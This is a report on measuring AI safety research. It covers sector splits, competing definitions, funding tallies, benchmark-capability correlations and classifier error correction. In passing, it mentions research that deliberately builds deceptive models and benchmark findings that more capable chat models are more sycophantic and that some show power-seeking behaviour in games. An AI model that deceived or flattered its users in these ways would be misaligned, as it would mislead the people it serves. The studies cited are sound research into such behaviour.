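# Estimating how AI safety research effort splits across companies, universities, nonprofits and governments

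## What is being measured and why

AI safety research is research meant to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm, whether through accident or misuse. Companies, universities, nonprofits and governments all do it, but nobody keeps a register of it. National statisticians report research and development (R&D) under fields such as natural sciences or engineering, which are far too broad to show safety research separately. Anyone who wants to know how much there is, or who does it, therefore has to estimate. Several groups have tried over the past decade by counting papers, people or money. Their estimates differ a good deal, partly because they define safety research differently.

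### Four sectors

Estimates often sort the work by the type of organisation that does it. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, is a company. The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) is part of the University of California, Berkeley. FAR AI is a nonprofit; CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023) describes FAR AI's niche as research that needs too many resources for academia and that industry is not yet ready to commercialise. The UK government's AI Security Institute, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, says it has over 100 technical staff.

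Ordinary R&D statistics use much the same four sectors. The OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015* (2015), the international guide to collecting such statistics, classifies an organisation as a business if it sells its output at an economically significant price. Other organisations are government bodies if a government controls them and private nonprofits if not. Providers of formal tertiary education are an exception and belong to higher education whether or not they sell their output. A non-market research centre also counts as higher education if a university controls its R&D, whatever the source of its money.

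That rule matters for AI safety because philanthropy pays for some of the best-known university work. Open Philanthropy, a large American funder since renamed Coefficient Giving, recommended just under $12 million to UC Berkeley over five years for CHAI. By the OECD's test CHAI is still a university centre, but sorting by funder would put it elsewhere. Open Philanthropy also supported CHAI indirectly, recommending $1,126,160 to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a nonprofit, to create a computing cluster for CHAI and hire someone to help run it. A tally of grants by recipient would count that sum under nonprofits, although the researchers who use the cluster work at a university.

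MATS is a harder case. It is a nonprofit that runs a twelve-week research fellowship, and its mentors include staff of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. For summer 2026 it planned for 120 fellows and 100 mentors, with the AI Security Institute among the organisations taking part. If a fellow who is also a doctoral student writes a paper with a mentor from Anthropic, a nonprofit, a university and a company all have a claim to it, and the legal form of MATS doesn't determine which sector the paper belongs to.

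Money from joint funds is also hard to assign to one sector. The Alignment Project, a fund led by the UK's AI Security Institute, supports research on alignment, which means getting AI systems to act as their developers intend. The institute puts the total at £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. Other backers include Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, the Canadian AI Safety Institute and the philanthropy Schmidt Sciences. The fund is a government programme if classified by who runs it, partly a company programme if classified by who pays, and belongs to the grantees' sectors if classified by who does the work. Any of these methods is defensible, but an estimate that switches between them will count some money twice and miss some altogether.

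### Papers, people, money and computing power

Papers are the easiest thing to count, because they are public and usually list their authors' affiliations. Counting them misses unpublished work, and probably misses more of it at companies than at universities, because company careers, unlike academic ones, mostly do not depend on publishing. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) lists reasons why a company might not publish a result: it might help competitors improve their own models, show attackers how to get round a safeguard, or have implications for national security, or the staff may not want the bother of writing a paper. The paper's own count also leaves out work that companies shared publicly in other forms, such as blog posts.

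Paper counts also depend on which languages they cover. *The state of global AI safety research*, from Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), omits articles published solely in Chinese. Papers also differ in how much work they take, since one may take two people a month and another may take thirty people a year.

Counting people gets closer to effort. Many researchers spend only part of their time on safety, so careful counts use full-time equivalents (FTEs), where one FTE is the equivalent of one person working full time. The 120 summer fellows at MATS, at three months each, come to about 30 FTEs over a year. It is hard to find out how much time each person spends on safety, especially inside companies. An early tally, the Centre for Effective Altruism's *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017), put Google DeepMind's technical safety group at between three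 and four FTEs at the end of 2016, based on anecdotal hiring information. A headcount also gives a first-year student the same weight as the head of a team.

Measuring effort by spending puts salaries, equipment and overheads on one scale, and many funders publish their grants. But measured spending can rise without a matching rise in research. The 2017 tally assumed that an industry researcher cost about $300,000 a year, including overheads and computing. On that assumption, a researcher who left a lightly funded nonprofit post for OpenAI would raise measured spending on their work roughly tenfold, without necessarily doing ten times the research. Several key researchers had just made such moves.

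Regranting and timing cause further errors. When one funder gives money to another, which passes it on, a tally can count the same money twice. In the 2017 tally, money from Elon Musk and Open Philanthropy reached a strategy centre through the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, and the author had to take care to count it only once. Grantees also spend money later than donors announce it. For the Future of Life Institute's 2015 grants, the author assumed that grantees spent nothing in 2015, 37 percent in 2016, 31 percent in 2017 and the rest afterwards.

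With those adjustments, the Centre for Effective Altruism put the 2014 total at $1.75 million, almost all of it at two organisations, the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California. The total rose to $3.28 million in 2015 and $6.56 million in 2016. Later summaries usually give about $9 million for 2017, but the tally itself forecast $10.5 million, and its author called the 2017 data "a very loose guess". These totals cover only organisations that explicitly worked to reduce the risk of human extinction or a comparable catastrophe from superintelligent machines. They exclude mainstream computer scientists who worked on, say, verifying that software behaves correctly.

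The next commonly quoted figure, $40 million for 2019, comes from 80,000 Hours' *How are resources in effective altruism allocated across issues?* (2021). 80,000 Hours is a careers-advice organisation, and effective altruism is a movement of people who try to do as much good as they can with their donations and careers. The author averaged Open Philanthropy's grants over 2017 to 2019, because large multi-year awards make annual totals fluctuate, and then added a guess for smaller donors. The author calls the result "extremely rough".

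Spending very likely grew between 2017 and 2019, but the fourfold difference between the two figures doesn't show how fast, because they measure different things. The 2017 tally was meant to include what companies spent on their own safety teams, while the 2019 figure covers only donations from within one movement. The 2019 figure also falls under the heading "potential risks from AI", which is not confined to research.

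80,000 Hours also shows how much the split of money can differ from the split of people. AI received 10 percent of the movement's funding, and about 18 percent of the movement's most engaged members worked on it. For global health, the figures were 44 percent and 6 percent. Global health was therefore more than four times as large as AI when measured by funding, but about a third of the size when measured by people.

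Computing power is a fourth measure, but outsiders can seldom use it because organisations rarely disclose how much goes to safety work. It can be a large cost. MATS pays its fellows a stipend of $6,400 a month and allows those on technical tracks up to $16,000 a month for computing. The AI Security Institute can offer Alignment Project grantees dedicated cloud computing on top of their grants, so a list of cash awards understates the support. A large AI company's public figures may not show its safety team's computing use at all.

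### The main research agendas

Safety research divides into agendas, lines of work with their own questions and methods. Seven come up again and again in the counts:

- Interpretability: working out, from a model's internal workings, what it represents and how it arrives at its outputs.
- Training from human feedback: using people's judgements of a model's outputs to make it produce more of what people approve of.
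- Robustness: improving a model's worst behaviour, especially on unusual or hostile inputs.
- Dangerous-capability evaluation: testing whether a model can do harmful things, such as breaking into computer systems, before deciding how to deploy it or whether to train it further.
- Scalable oversight: finding ways for people to supervise AI systems whose work is too difficult or too plentiful for them to check unaided.
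- Model organisms of misalignment: deliberately building models that deceive or otherwise misbehave, in order to study them and try out remedies.
- Multi-agent safety: understanding and reducing the risks that arise when AI systems interact with one another.

The boundaries between these categories are a choice. Delaney and colleagues put scalable oversight inside a larger category called "enhancing human feedback". Scalable oversight includes methods such as debate, in which two copies of an AI system argue and a human judge decides between them. Listing oversight separately would give a smaller figure for human feedback from the same papers. The team also placed each paper in its single best-fitting category, so a paper that served two agendas counts for only one.

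### Who uses the estimates

Funders have the most direct use for these estimates. A foundation that does not know what companies are already doing may pay for the same work again. Delaney and colleagues make this argument and add that funders might want to back different approaches from the companies', so that the whole field does not depend on one. They caution that funders cannot identify good grants from the counts alone, because they also need to know how promising an approach is, whether it might do harm, and who is well placed to carry it out.

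Governments use such information to set budgets and are increasingly graded on it. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) scores countries partly on whether they have a national safety research body or programme, whether the government has dedicated funding for the field, and whether domestic institutions have published safety research since 2024. As worded, these criteria test whether something exists, not how large it is, so a country with one small grant programme meets the funding criterion as fully as a country with a very large one. Arguing for a bigger budget requires knowing the amounts. When the UK set up the Alignment Project, the technology news site DIGIT quoted Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, calling alignment one of the most "under-resourced challenges of our time".

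People choosing a topic or a career usually compare the current allocation with an ideal one. Those surveyed at a 2020 meeting of people active in effective altruism thought that 28 percent of the movement's resources should go to AI, while 80,000 Hours estimated that 13 percent of its money and labour actually did. However, 80,000 Hours advised readers to give such comparisons little weight relative to personal fit.

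The split by sector also matters because companies study the safety of products they sell. In the interviews behind *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), several experts worried about the rigour and neutrality of industry research and about the influence of commercial incentives on the field. The study also acknowledges that companies bring skilled researchers and data from widely used systems. Both the concerns and the advantages would matter more if most safety research came from companies.

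Some campaigners want a fixed share of AI research spending to go to safety. In October 2023, after a meeting at Ditchley Park, near Oxford, scientists from China, the United States, Britain and elsewhere called on leading AI developers to spend at least one third of their AI R&D on safety. Their joint statement, published by CHAI, also asked governments to fund academic and nonprofit work on safety and governance in at least the same proportion. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023; published in *Science* in May 2024) called for major technology companies and public funders to put at least a third of their AI R&D budgets into safety. As evidence of the shortfall, it cited an estimate that only 1 to 3 percent of AI publications were on safety. ETO's figure was similar, at 2 percent, while *Whose Safety?* (2026) found 6.4 percent among papers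 accepted in 2025 at the conferences it covered.

The one third demanded is a share of budgets, but the 1 to 3 percent cited as evidence is a share of publications, which is weak evidence of what companies spend. The third would also cover more than safety in the narrow sense. Bengio and colleagues include "ethical use", and their list of research challenges includes reducing bias and reflecting the values of the many populations that AI affects. Delaney and colleagues, who counted only work on large-scale misuse and accidents, would probably have left most of that out. Checking whether a company met the target would require its R&D budget broken down by project and an agreed list of qualifying projects.

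## Deciding what counts as safety research

There is no agreed list of what counts as AI safety research. ETO had to write its own definition before counting anything because, as it points out, AI safety has no authoritative journal and no category in the main repositories of papers. Toner and Acharya (2022) met the same difficulty in *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, written at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), the Georgetown centre that runs ETO. They called AI safety "a fuzzy catch-all" and used the term only for technical work. Four definitions now in use differ considerably in what they include.

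### Four working definitions

ETO's definition covers a broad range of technical work. A paper counts if its main subject is getting AI systems to do what they are meant to do, "with minimal adverse side effects", when people use them in the real world. This includes work on robustness, explainability, alignment, monitoring and bias. Bias is included because ETO assumes that developers, who seldom state their intentions, do not intend anything a reasonable outsider would condemn. Under that assumption, a credit-scoring system that discriminates by race is failing at its intended function, just like a self-driving car that kills someone.

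ETO requires a direct link to deployed systems, so a method for making a system follow utilitarian values counts, but an argument that developers ought to favour utilitarianism does not. ETO also excludes research that uses AI to solve a safety problem from another field, such as detecting intruders in a computer network, and most work on privacy-preserving machine learning. Public-policy papers are "less likely" to qualify, because they mostly deal with developers' incentives rather than how to build safe systems. Research agendas are excluded too. Read strictly, that rule would remove *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), which *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) credits with setting the field's early technical agenda.

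*How much of ML research is about AI safety*, a 2026 count of papers accepted at three large machine-learning conferences, uses a much narrower definition. A language model reads each title and abstract and assigns the paper to one of four categories: frontier safety and misalignment; truthfulness, reliability and explainability; ethics and fairness; or general capabilities. Only the first counts as AI safety. Its 17 subdomains include some nontechnical ones, such as policy and governance and the welfare of AI systems. The hardest line to draw is probably between interpretability, which counts as safety, and explainable AI, which doesn't, because both try to explain a model's outputs. The study calls the boundary "inherently fuzzy". Its rubric and the model's reasoning on every safety paper are public, so readers who disagree can reclassify the papers.

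Delaney and colleagues count research into "safe AI development", meaning technical work on building systems that are unlikely to pose large-scale risks of accident or misuse. This is wider than alignment because it includes work such as making a model forget how to do dangerous things. They exclude fixes to systems already in use, technical tools for governance, such as ways of making models harder to steal, and work on the surroundings in which AI operates, such as using AI to strengthen defences against AI-enabled cyberattacks. Many people would call much of this work safety research, and Delaney and colleagues consider all of it potentially valuable, but they treat these areas as separate topics.

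Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, wanted to know what happens after release, so their "safety and reliability" covers technical and policy research over a product's whole life. Their eight categories include privacy and security, ethics and bias, policy and governance, and the behaviour of products on the market, such as chatbots that flatter their users. This definition covers the widest range of topics of the four, but the study is limited to generative AI. Papers had to use a term such as "language model", "GPT" or "transformer" in the title or abstract, unless they came from Anthropic's or OpenAI's own websites. Strauss and colleagues then searched for some two dozen safety words, including "evaluation", "control" and "testing", which appear in all kinds of papers. About half the papers passed this search, and a language model then filtered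 out most of those.

Six invented papers show how much the choice of definition affects what counts as safety research. The classifications below are based on the published wording of each definition and do not come from the four studies themselves.

| Paper | ETO | Conference count | Delaney and colleagues | Strauss and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A better method of training from human feedback | Yes, as alignment; doubtful if it mainly stresses benchmark gains | Yes, as alignment training | Yes, as enhancing human feedback | Yes, as alignment |
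| A robustness test for car vision | Yes | Probably not: reliability is a separate class | Probably not: the accidents are not large-scale | Only if it uses a term such as "transformer" |
| A study of bias in hiring software | Yes | No: ethics and fairness | No | Yes, if the software uses a language model |
| A paper on licensing AI developers | Probably not: public policy | Yes, if it concerns frontier AI | No: not technical | Yes, if it uses a term such as "foundation model" |
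| A method for reducing false statements | Probably | No: truthfulness | Only if it concerns honesty, meaning that a model reports what it believes | Yes, as reliability |
| An interpretability paper | Yes | Yes, unless it falls under explainable AI | Yes, if it studies a model's internal workings | Yes, if it studies generative models |

Only the human-feedback and interpretability papers would likely count as safety research under all four definitions. ETO would probably accept five of the six papers, and Delaney and colleagues two or three. A narrower definition can also include papers that a broader one excludes. For example, the licensing paper probably fails ETO's definition but can meet the conference count's, which is much narrower on most other topics. Subtracting a narrow published count from a broad one therefore does not give the amount of "other" safety research.

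Wording alone can decide whether a paper counts as safety research. If two teams ran the same tests on the same car-vision models, but only one used the word "transformer" in its abstract, Strauss and colleagues' filter would include only that team's paper.

### How often two readers agree

ETO checked how consistently people could apply a written definition of safety research. According to ETO's *Documentation*, its staff read the titles and abstracts of 2,806 articles and marked each as safety research or not. Other CSET researchers independently labelled 256 of the same articles using the same definition, and the two sets of labels agreed on 75 percent of them and differed on about 64 articles.

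The 75 percent agreement between ETO's readers is weaker than it sounds, because two people labelling articles at random would also agree fairly often. If each marked half the articles as safety research, they would agree on 50 percent by chance, and 75 percent would be halfway between chance and perfect agreement. If each marked only 30 percent, they would agree on 58 percent by chance, and 75 percent would be about 40 percent of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

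In ETO's defence, its articles were harder to sort than a random sample of AI research, because staff had drawn partly on conferences and workshops relevant to safety, where borderline papers are common. Readers would presumably agree more often about papers on a topic like faster training.

Disagreement distorts the total when one reader accepts more of the disputed papers than the other. If each reader accepted half of the 64 disputed papers, both would report the same number of safety papers, though not the same papers. If one reader rejected all 64, their totals would differ by 64, a quarter of the sample. The agreement rate is the same in both cases, so a careful count also includes how many papers each reader accepted.

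Disagreement probably varies by topic as well. Toner and Acharya found that identifying interpretability research was "far more of a judgment call" than identifying robustness research. They left out work on "disentanglement", which trains models to map onto the real world more clearly. This work helps interpretability, but researchers often pursue it for other reasons. A group of papers on language processing was even harder to classify, because some examined how models represent language and others just looked for better ways to build and test them. Interpretability is the largest subdomain in the conference count, so uncertainty about what belongs in it affects the total more than uncertainty about a small topic.

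### Work that makes models both safer and more useful

Training from human feedback began as a safety technique. It also makes chatbots more helpful, so companies have a commercial reason to improve it whatever they think about safety. Delaney and colleagues accept that no clear boundary separates safety research from capabilities research, and they count this work in full. ETO instead considers how the research is justified in the paper. It excludes general improvements in accuracy or efficiency, and a paper is less likely to qualify if the justification is based on benchmark gains. This is workable, but a team could write up the same method in a way that qualifies or in a way that doesn't.

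Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, tried to settle the matter by measurement. They worried that developers could pass off ordinary capability gains as progress on safety, the practice the title describes. They took 26 chat models' results on 12 standard tests of abilities such as knowledge and reasoning, and reduced them to a single capability score for each model. They used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of tests along which the models differ most. This combination accounted for about 71 percent of the variation. They then ranked the models by capability and by their results on each safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between the rankings. A correlation of 1 means the same order, 0 no relation and −1 the reverse order.

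The table gives some of the correlations Ren and colleagues found. They oriented the benchmarks so that a higher score always means a safer model.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding of long passages; used in scalable-oversight experiments | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognition of everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoidance of common misconceptions | 0.81 |
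| MT-Bench | Quality of conversation, as people would judge it | 0.79 |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science questions; used in scalable-oversight experiments | 0.78 |
| Discrim-Eval | Differences between groups in decisions such as loans | 0.33 |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Reliance on stereotypes when the answer is unclear | −0.37 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Harmful and power-seeking behaviour in text games | −0.50 |
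| Sycophancy | Repeating the answer that the user prefers | −0.67 |

The capability tests correlated with one another at 0.68 on average, and the top five benchmarks in the table correlated with general capability at least that strongly. More capable models did worse on sycophancy.

Ren and colleagues propose defining safety research as a set of goals that are measurably distinct from general capability. That would change several of the classifications in the table of invented papers. It would probably exclude the human-feedback paper, which all four definitions accept, and include the study of hiring bias, which two of them reject.

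The correlations can't support this. They describe how benchmarks rank different models, whereas a research paper often compares techniques on the same model. Ren and colleagues found that the Brier score, which measures how well a model's stated confidence matches the truth, correlated almost perfectly with accuracy across models, but they accept that it may work properly for comparing techniques on a single model. GPQA and QuALITY are a poor guide for another reason. They are sets of hard questions that researchers use in oversight experiments. A model's score on them is weak evidence of whether a less capable supervisor could have caught its mistakes, which is what oversight researchers are trying to find out.

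The benefit can still be real when the correlation is high. If more capable models repeat fewer misconceptions, their users are somewhat better off. Ren and colleagues object that this improvement would have happened anyway, and that safety research ought to add something to it.

Later studies mostly confirm the problem with these benchmarks but make it harder to act on. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) treats the finding as part of a broader problem, that many benchmarks do not measure what their makers claim. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them about safety. Benchmarks for the same safety concept often ranked the models quite differently. Accuracy on BBQ, which is intended to measure bias, correlated more closely with reasoning tests than with other bias tests, yet it is often the only bias result that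 companies report for new commercial models. Ren and colleagues had similarly found that scores on BBQ questions whose context supplies the answer had a 0.77 correlation with capability, unlike scores on the ambiguous questions.

Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, found that the link between safety scores and general capability can depend on the scoring rule. They used R-Judge, in which a model reads records of AI agents at work and flags the unsafe ones. Scores on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, correlated at 0.71 with balanced accuracy, which averages a model's success on safe and unsafe records, but at only 0.16 with the share of safe records that a model correctly passed. The second correlation had been 0.85 when they had tested only nine models, and it fell sharply once they had tested twenty. Ren and colleagues tested 26 models, so their figures deserve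 some caution for the same reason. On R-Judge's usual headline score, a program that always answered "unsafe" would have beaten five of the 21 real models.

The word "safety" in a benchmark's name is also weak evidence that it measures safety. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that only 79 explicitly grounded their definitions or measures in an established framework, regulation or social standard. It is therefore unreliable to count a paper because it uses a safety benchmark, or to exclude it because of a correlation with capability. It is better to label dual-purpose papers separately and report the total with and without them. Including or excluding these papers probably affects the figures for companies most, since companies have the strongest commercial reasons to do research that also improves their products.

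### Present harms and catastrophic risks

People also disagree about whether research on harms that AI already causes, such as discrimination, should be counted with research on catastrophes that more advanced systems might cause. Harding and Kirk-Giannini think it should. They count a project as AI safety research if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI, whatever the size of the harm. They would still exclude a good deal, including much work on who may legitimately hold power over AI and on justice for people it has harmed.

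Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue, in part, that different AI risks have overlapping causes and are studied with overlapping methods. A language model's hate speech and its bomb-making instructions both come from the text it learned from. Most technical safety research also consists of experiments on existing models, whichever risks the researchers have in mind. If two papers reported similar experiments but only one linked the results to future systems, a definition restricted to catastrophe would favour that paper, which Harding and Kirk-Giannini regard as gatekeeping.

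Framing is a serious problem for anyone counting papers, because classifiers and human labellers often read only the title and abstract, where researchers explain why their work matters. A narrow count therefore partly measures how many researchers describe their work in terms of advanced AI. It would rise if that framing became fashionable, even if the research itself stayed the same.

Some readers may worry that work on catastrophic risks would get lost in such a broad field. Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply that this work would lose only its automatic priority, and would still come first wherever it was expected to prevent more harm than other work. But they suspect it won't prevent more harm, so their reply is unlikely to reassure those readers.

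*AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) also favours a broad definition of the field, based on a review of mainly peer-reviewed papers. The review found a wide range of motives and problems, and it disputes the common picture of safety research as chiefly about human extinction, without dismissing that concern. The choice of literature may have affected the result, though, because much of the writing on extinction has appeared outside peer-reviewed journals and conferences.

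*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, a 2020 research agenda, shows why someone might count existential safety research separately. Its authors knew of no technical agenda that discussed at length the risk of AI destroying humanity. A total that combined research on this risk with work on bias and reliability could have grown for years without revealing the gap. The agenda does not claim that existential safety overrides other priorities, and it welcomes that many of the relevant principles have counterparts in present-day safety and ethics.

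Scope can also narrow for practical reasons. The *International AI Safety Report* (2026), a scientific assessment begun after the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park, covers "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities. The 2025 edition also covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects. The new edition says it focuses on the issues that remain most uncertain in order to complement broader assessments, including one by a United Nations scientific panel. Leaving topics to other assessments does not imply that they matter less. The 2026 edition still covers effects on jobs, so "emerging" does not mean "catastrophic". Anyone who used the report's scope to define safety research in an annual count would have recorded a fall in 2026, even if every researcher had carried on as before.

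In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) compared 1,770 papers on AI ethics with 1,780 on AI safety. The ethics papers dealt more with injustice and tangible harm, and the safety papers more with anticipating risks from AI's capabilities. Researchers in both fields worried about transparency, reproducibility and weak governance, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh want the two fields to work together on those problems instead of attacking or ignoring each other.

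The near-equal totals are not evidence that the fields are equal in size, because the two sets of papers were collected differently. The ethics papers are the proceedings of two conferences since 2018, while the safety papers come from an earlier review and from a chosen list of organisations and individuals. This method also sorts papers partly by community. An interpretability paper at one of the ethics conferences is counted as ethics, although it would probably qualify as safety research under all four definitions above.

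Harding and Kirk-Giannini make a reasonable case for treating safety research as one field, but an estimate can still report its parts separately. A single total hides the breakdown that funders need, whether they are concerned about discrimination or about losing control of AI. Counting only work that mentions catastrophe is too narrow, because it excludes useful research on robustness or oversight whose authors described it more modestly.

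### Publishing a narrow and a broad count

The most practical approach is to publish a narrow count and a broad count together. The narrow count can follow Delaney and colleagues and cover technical work on large-scale accidents and misuse, with papers classified as far as possible by what the researchers did. The broad count adds work on present harms, reliability, policy and deployed products. Both should come from the same set of papers, and every paper in the narrow count should also be in the broad one. ETO's published figure and the one from the conference count can't be paired this way, because the two studies cover different papers as well as different topics.

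The broad count would include all six invented papers. The narrow count would include the human-feedback paper, and also the interpretability paper if it studies a model's internal workings. Labeling the human-feedback paper as dual-purpose would show readers that half of the narrow count is research that also makes products more useful.

Both counts can then be split by sector. If universities lead on the broad count and companies on the narrow one, any claim about which sector does more safety research has to state the definition it uses. Researchers doing the count should publish their decisions on borderline papers, have two people label a sample under each definition, and keep both definitions fixed from year to year. If a definition has to change, they should recount the earlier years under the new one before reporting a trend.

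## Counting safety papers and their share of AI research

After settling on a definition, researchers count safety papers in six steps. They choose a body of papers, label a sample by hand, train or prompt a classifier (a program that sorts papers into safety and not safety), and run it on the whole body. Then they correct the result for the classifier's errors and divide it by a stated total, such as all AI papers from the same years. Two recent counts reached very different shares, though both can be right. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* put safety at about 2 percent of AI research from 2018 to 2023, while the conference count put it at 8.3 percent of the papers accepted so far in 2026.

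### Choosing the papers

ETO searches its Merged Academic Corpus, a collection of over 280 million scholarly articles from five sources. One source is arXiv, the largest repository of preprints, which are papers that researchers post before or without peer review. Authors and editors tag arXiv papers by subject, and ETO used these tagged papers to train models that identify AI articles. It then ran the models on every article since 2010 with an English title or abstract. An article counts as AI safety research only if both these models and a separate safety classifier select it, so the count leaves out any safety paper that the AI models miss.

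The same work often appears as a preprint, then as a conference paper and later in a journal, and would be counted three times unless duplicates are removed. ETO treats two records as one article if they match on two of the following: title, abstract, reference list and DOI (a permanent identifier). One match is enough if the year or the authors' surnames also agree. This kind of matching can still miss duplicates when a paper has been heavily revised. The full text of 45 safety papers from ICML 2026 could not be retrieved for the conference count because their titles had changed so much by the final version.

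The conference count used a closed list of all 55,794 papers that ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS accepted from 2019 to mid-2026. A closed list has few duplicates and gives an exact total for calculating safety's share. But these conferences accept only 20 to 30 percent of submissions, so a change in reviewers' tastes can look like a change in how much safety research people do.

### Labelling and classifying

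The simplest classifier is a keyword search. Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020), in *AI safety*, searched three databases for eleven topics, including value alignment, reward hacking and explainability. They adjusted each query until its precision, the share of retrieved papers that were on topic, was about 90 percent in a sample. This reduced coverage, because they had to leave out topics such as verifiability, for which no query was precise enough.

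A search can also be precise but cover too broad a topic. "Decision trees", "fuzzy systems" and "genetic algorithms" were among the most common technical keywords in the papers that Juric and colleagues found. Their search probably included a lot of older work on models that are easy to interpret, which few people would now call safety research.

ETO built a classifier to identify safety research, using 2,806 articles that its staff had labelled by hand and 15,000 unlabelled AI articles. It mixed the two sets, then used 70 percent of the mixture to train the classifier, 15 percent to test it and 15 percent to develop labelling rules. ETO wrote 83 rules, each of which could produce a vote on whether an article was safety research. Of these, 69 used words, text patterns, venues or dates, and 14 used whether the article belonged to a group of similarly worded articles. ETO kept only rules with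 a precision of at least 74 percent on the development articles.

The average development article received about five votes, and the rules disagreed on roughly one article in ten. Software combined the votes into a provisional label for each training article, and ETO trained a logistic regression, a simple statistical model, on those labels. This meant the staff didn't have to read thousands more abstracts. But people wrote the rules with a particular vocabulary in mind, so the model may miss newer topics that use different words.

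Measured against ETO staff's labels on the test articles, the classifier had a precision of 73.1 percent and a recall (the share of safety papers it found) of 79.8 percent. Disagreements between human readers about what counts as safety research therefore affect both scores.

For the conference count, a language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, applied the rubric without further training. It also rated each safety paper on a seven-point scale for how central safety was to the paper, so readers can recount with a stricter cut-off. The write-up reports no precision or recall, so readers can't tell how many papers the model misclassified.

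ETO now prompts a language model to identify papers on two newer subjects, large language models and chip design. The model first summarises each paper in one sentence, then classifies the summary. This method needed far fewer hand-labelled papers, but some are still needed to measure its errors.

### The published totals

ETO has released three editions of its count, each covering six years. The table combines its published figures with totals calculated from them.

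| Years | Safety articles | AI articles | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017–2022 | About 30,000 | About 1.2 million | Published as 2%; the totals give 2.5% |
| 2018–2023 | About 45,000 | | Published as about 2% |
| 2019–2024 | About 55,000 to 57,500 (calculated) | About 1.80 to 1.88 million (calculated) | About 3% (calculated) |

The safety total in the first row comes from ETO's first edition and the AI total from ETO's *The state of global AI research*.

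The last row, from the 2026 refresh, is based on country figures. ETO lists 11,829 safety articles with an American author, 21 percent of the world total, which implies a total of at least 55,000 after allowing for rounding. The German figures, 2,588 articles and 5 percent, imply a total of at most about 57,500. Similarly, ETO's 459,932 AI articles with a Chinese author, at 25 percent, imply 1.80 to 1.88 million AI articles altogether. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* supports that estimate by describing nearly 200,000 articles on AI in medicine as roughly 10 percent of AI research.

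Rounding accounts for part of the apparent rise in safety's share from 2 to 3 percent in the table. Part may also come from changes in the data, because ETO updated its sources and its method of identifying organisations in October 2025. The American figures don't match well between editions. In the 2018–2023 edition, American organisations contributed to 30 percent of about 45,000 safety articles, or roughly 13,500. The updated edition has 11,829, even though it replaced 2018, when the field was small, with 2024. American safety research is unlikely to have shrunk, since ETO reports that it grew 66 percent between 2019 and 2024. The yearly figures within one edition are a better measure of the trend.

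Within the 2018–2023 edition, ETO found that yearly output grew by 312 percent, or just over fourfold. The conference count grew much faster, but from a much smaller base.

| Year | Safety share | Safety papers | All accepted papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.3% | 9 | 2,701 |
| 2020 | 0.7% | 26 | 3,669 |
| 2021 | 0.7% | 31 | 4,674 |
| 2022 | 1.0% | 48 | 4,998 |
| 2023 | 1.5% | 101 | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 4.2% | 370 | 8,905 |
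| 2025 | 6.1% | 744 | 12,249 |
| 2026, without NeurIPS | 8.3% | 999 | 11,979 |

The 2026 row covers only ICLR and ICML. Safety's share has been similar at all three conferences, so adding NeurIPS will probably change the number of papers much more than the percentage. The share grew about 25-fold from 2019, but the 2019 figure is based on only nine papers, so a few errors in that count would change the growth estimate a lot.

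### Correcting for the classifier's errors

Neither count corrects its totals for the classifier's mistakes. A classifier misses some safety papers, which lowers the total, and wrongly flags some other papers, which raises it. The false-positive rate is the share of non-safety papers that it wrongly flags. The share of papers that the classifier flags, the observed share, is then:

observed share = true share × recall + (1 − true share) × false-positive rate

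Solving for the true share gives:

true share = (observed share − false-positive rate) / (recall − false-positive rate)

Epidemiologists use the same formula to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

Suppose a classifier with ETO's recall of 0.798 and a false-positive rate of 0.5 percent flags 2,000 of 100,000 AI papers, an observed share of 2 percent. The true share is (0.02 − 0.005) / (0.798 − 0.005), or about 1.9 percent, which is about 1,890 safety papers. The classifier correctly flags about 1,510 of those and wrongly flags about 490 of the other 98,110, for a total of 2,000.

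The next table repeats the calculation for other false-positive rates, keeping the observed share at 2 percent and recall at 79.8 percent.

| False-positive rate | True share | Precision among flagged papers |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.5% | 100% |
| 0.2% | 2.3% | 90% |
| 0.5% | 1.9% | 75% |
| 1% | 1.3% | 51% |
| 2% | 0% | 0% |

Very small error rates matter because almost all AI papers are about something other than safety. Raising the false-positive rate from 0.2 to 1 percent adds only eight wrongly flagged papers per thousand, but it cuts the estimate by more than 40 percent.

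ETO doesn't report a false-positive rate, but its other scores imply one for the test articles. ETO gives an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 76.3 percent for safety articles and an average F1 of 82.5 percent across safety and non-safety articles, so the non-safety F1 must be 88.7 percent. ETO's scores imply that about 31 percent of the labelled test articles were safety research and that the classifier wrongly flagged about 13 percent of the rest.

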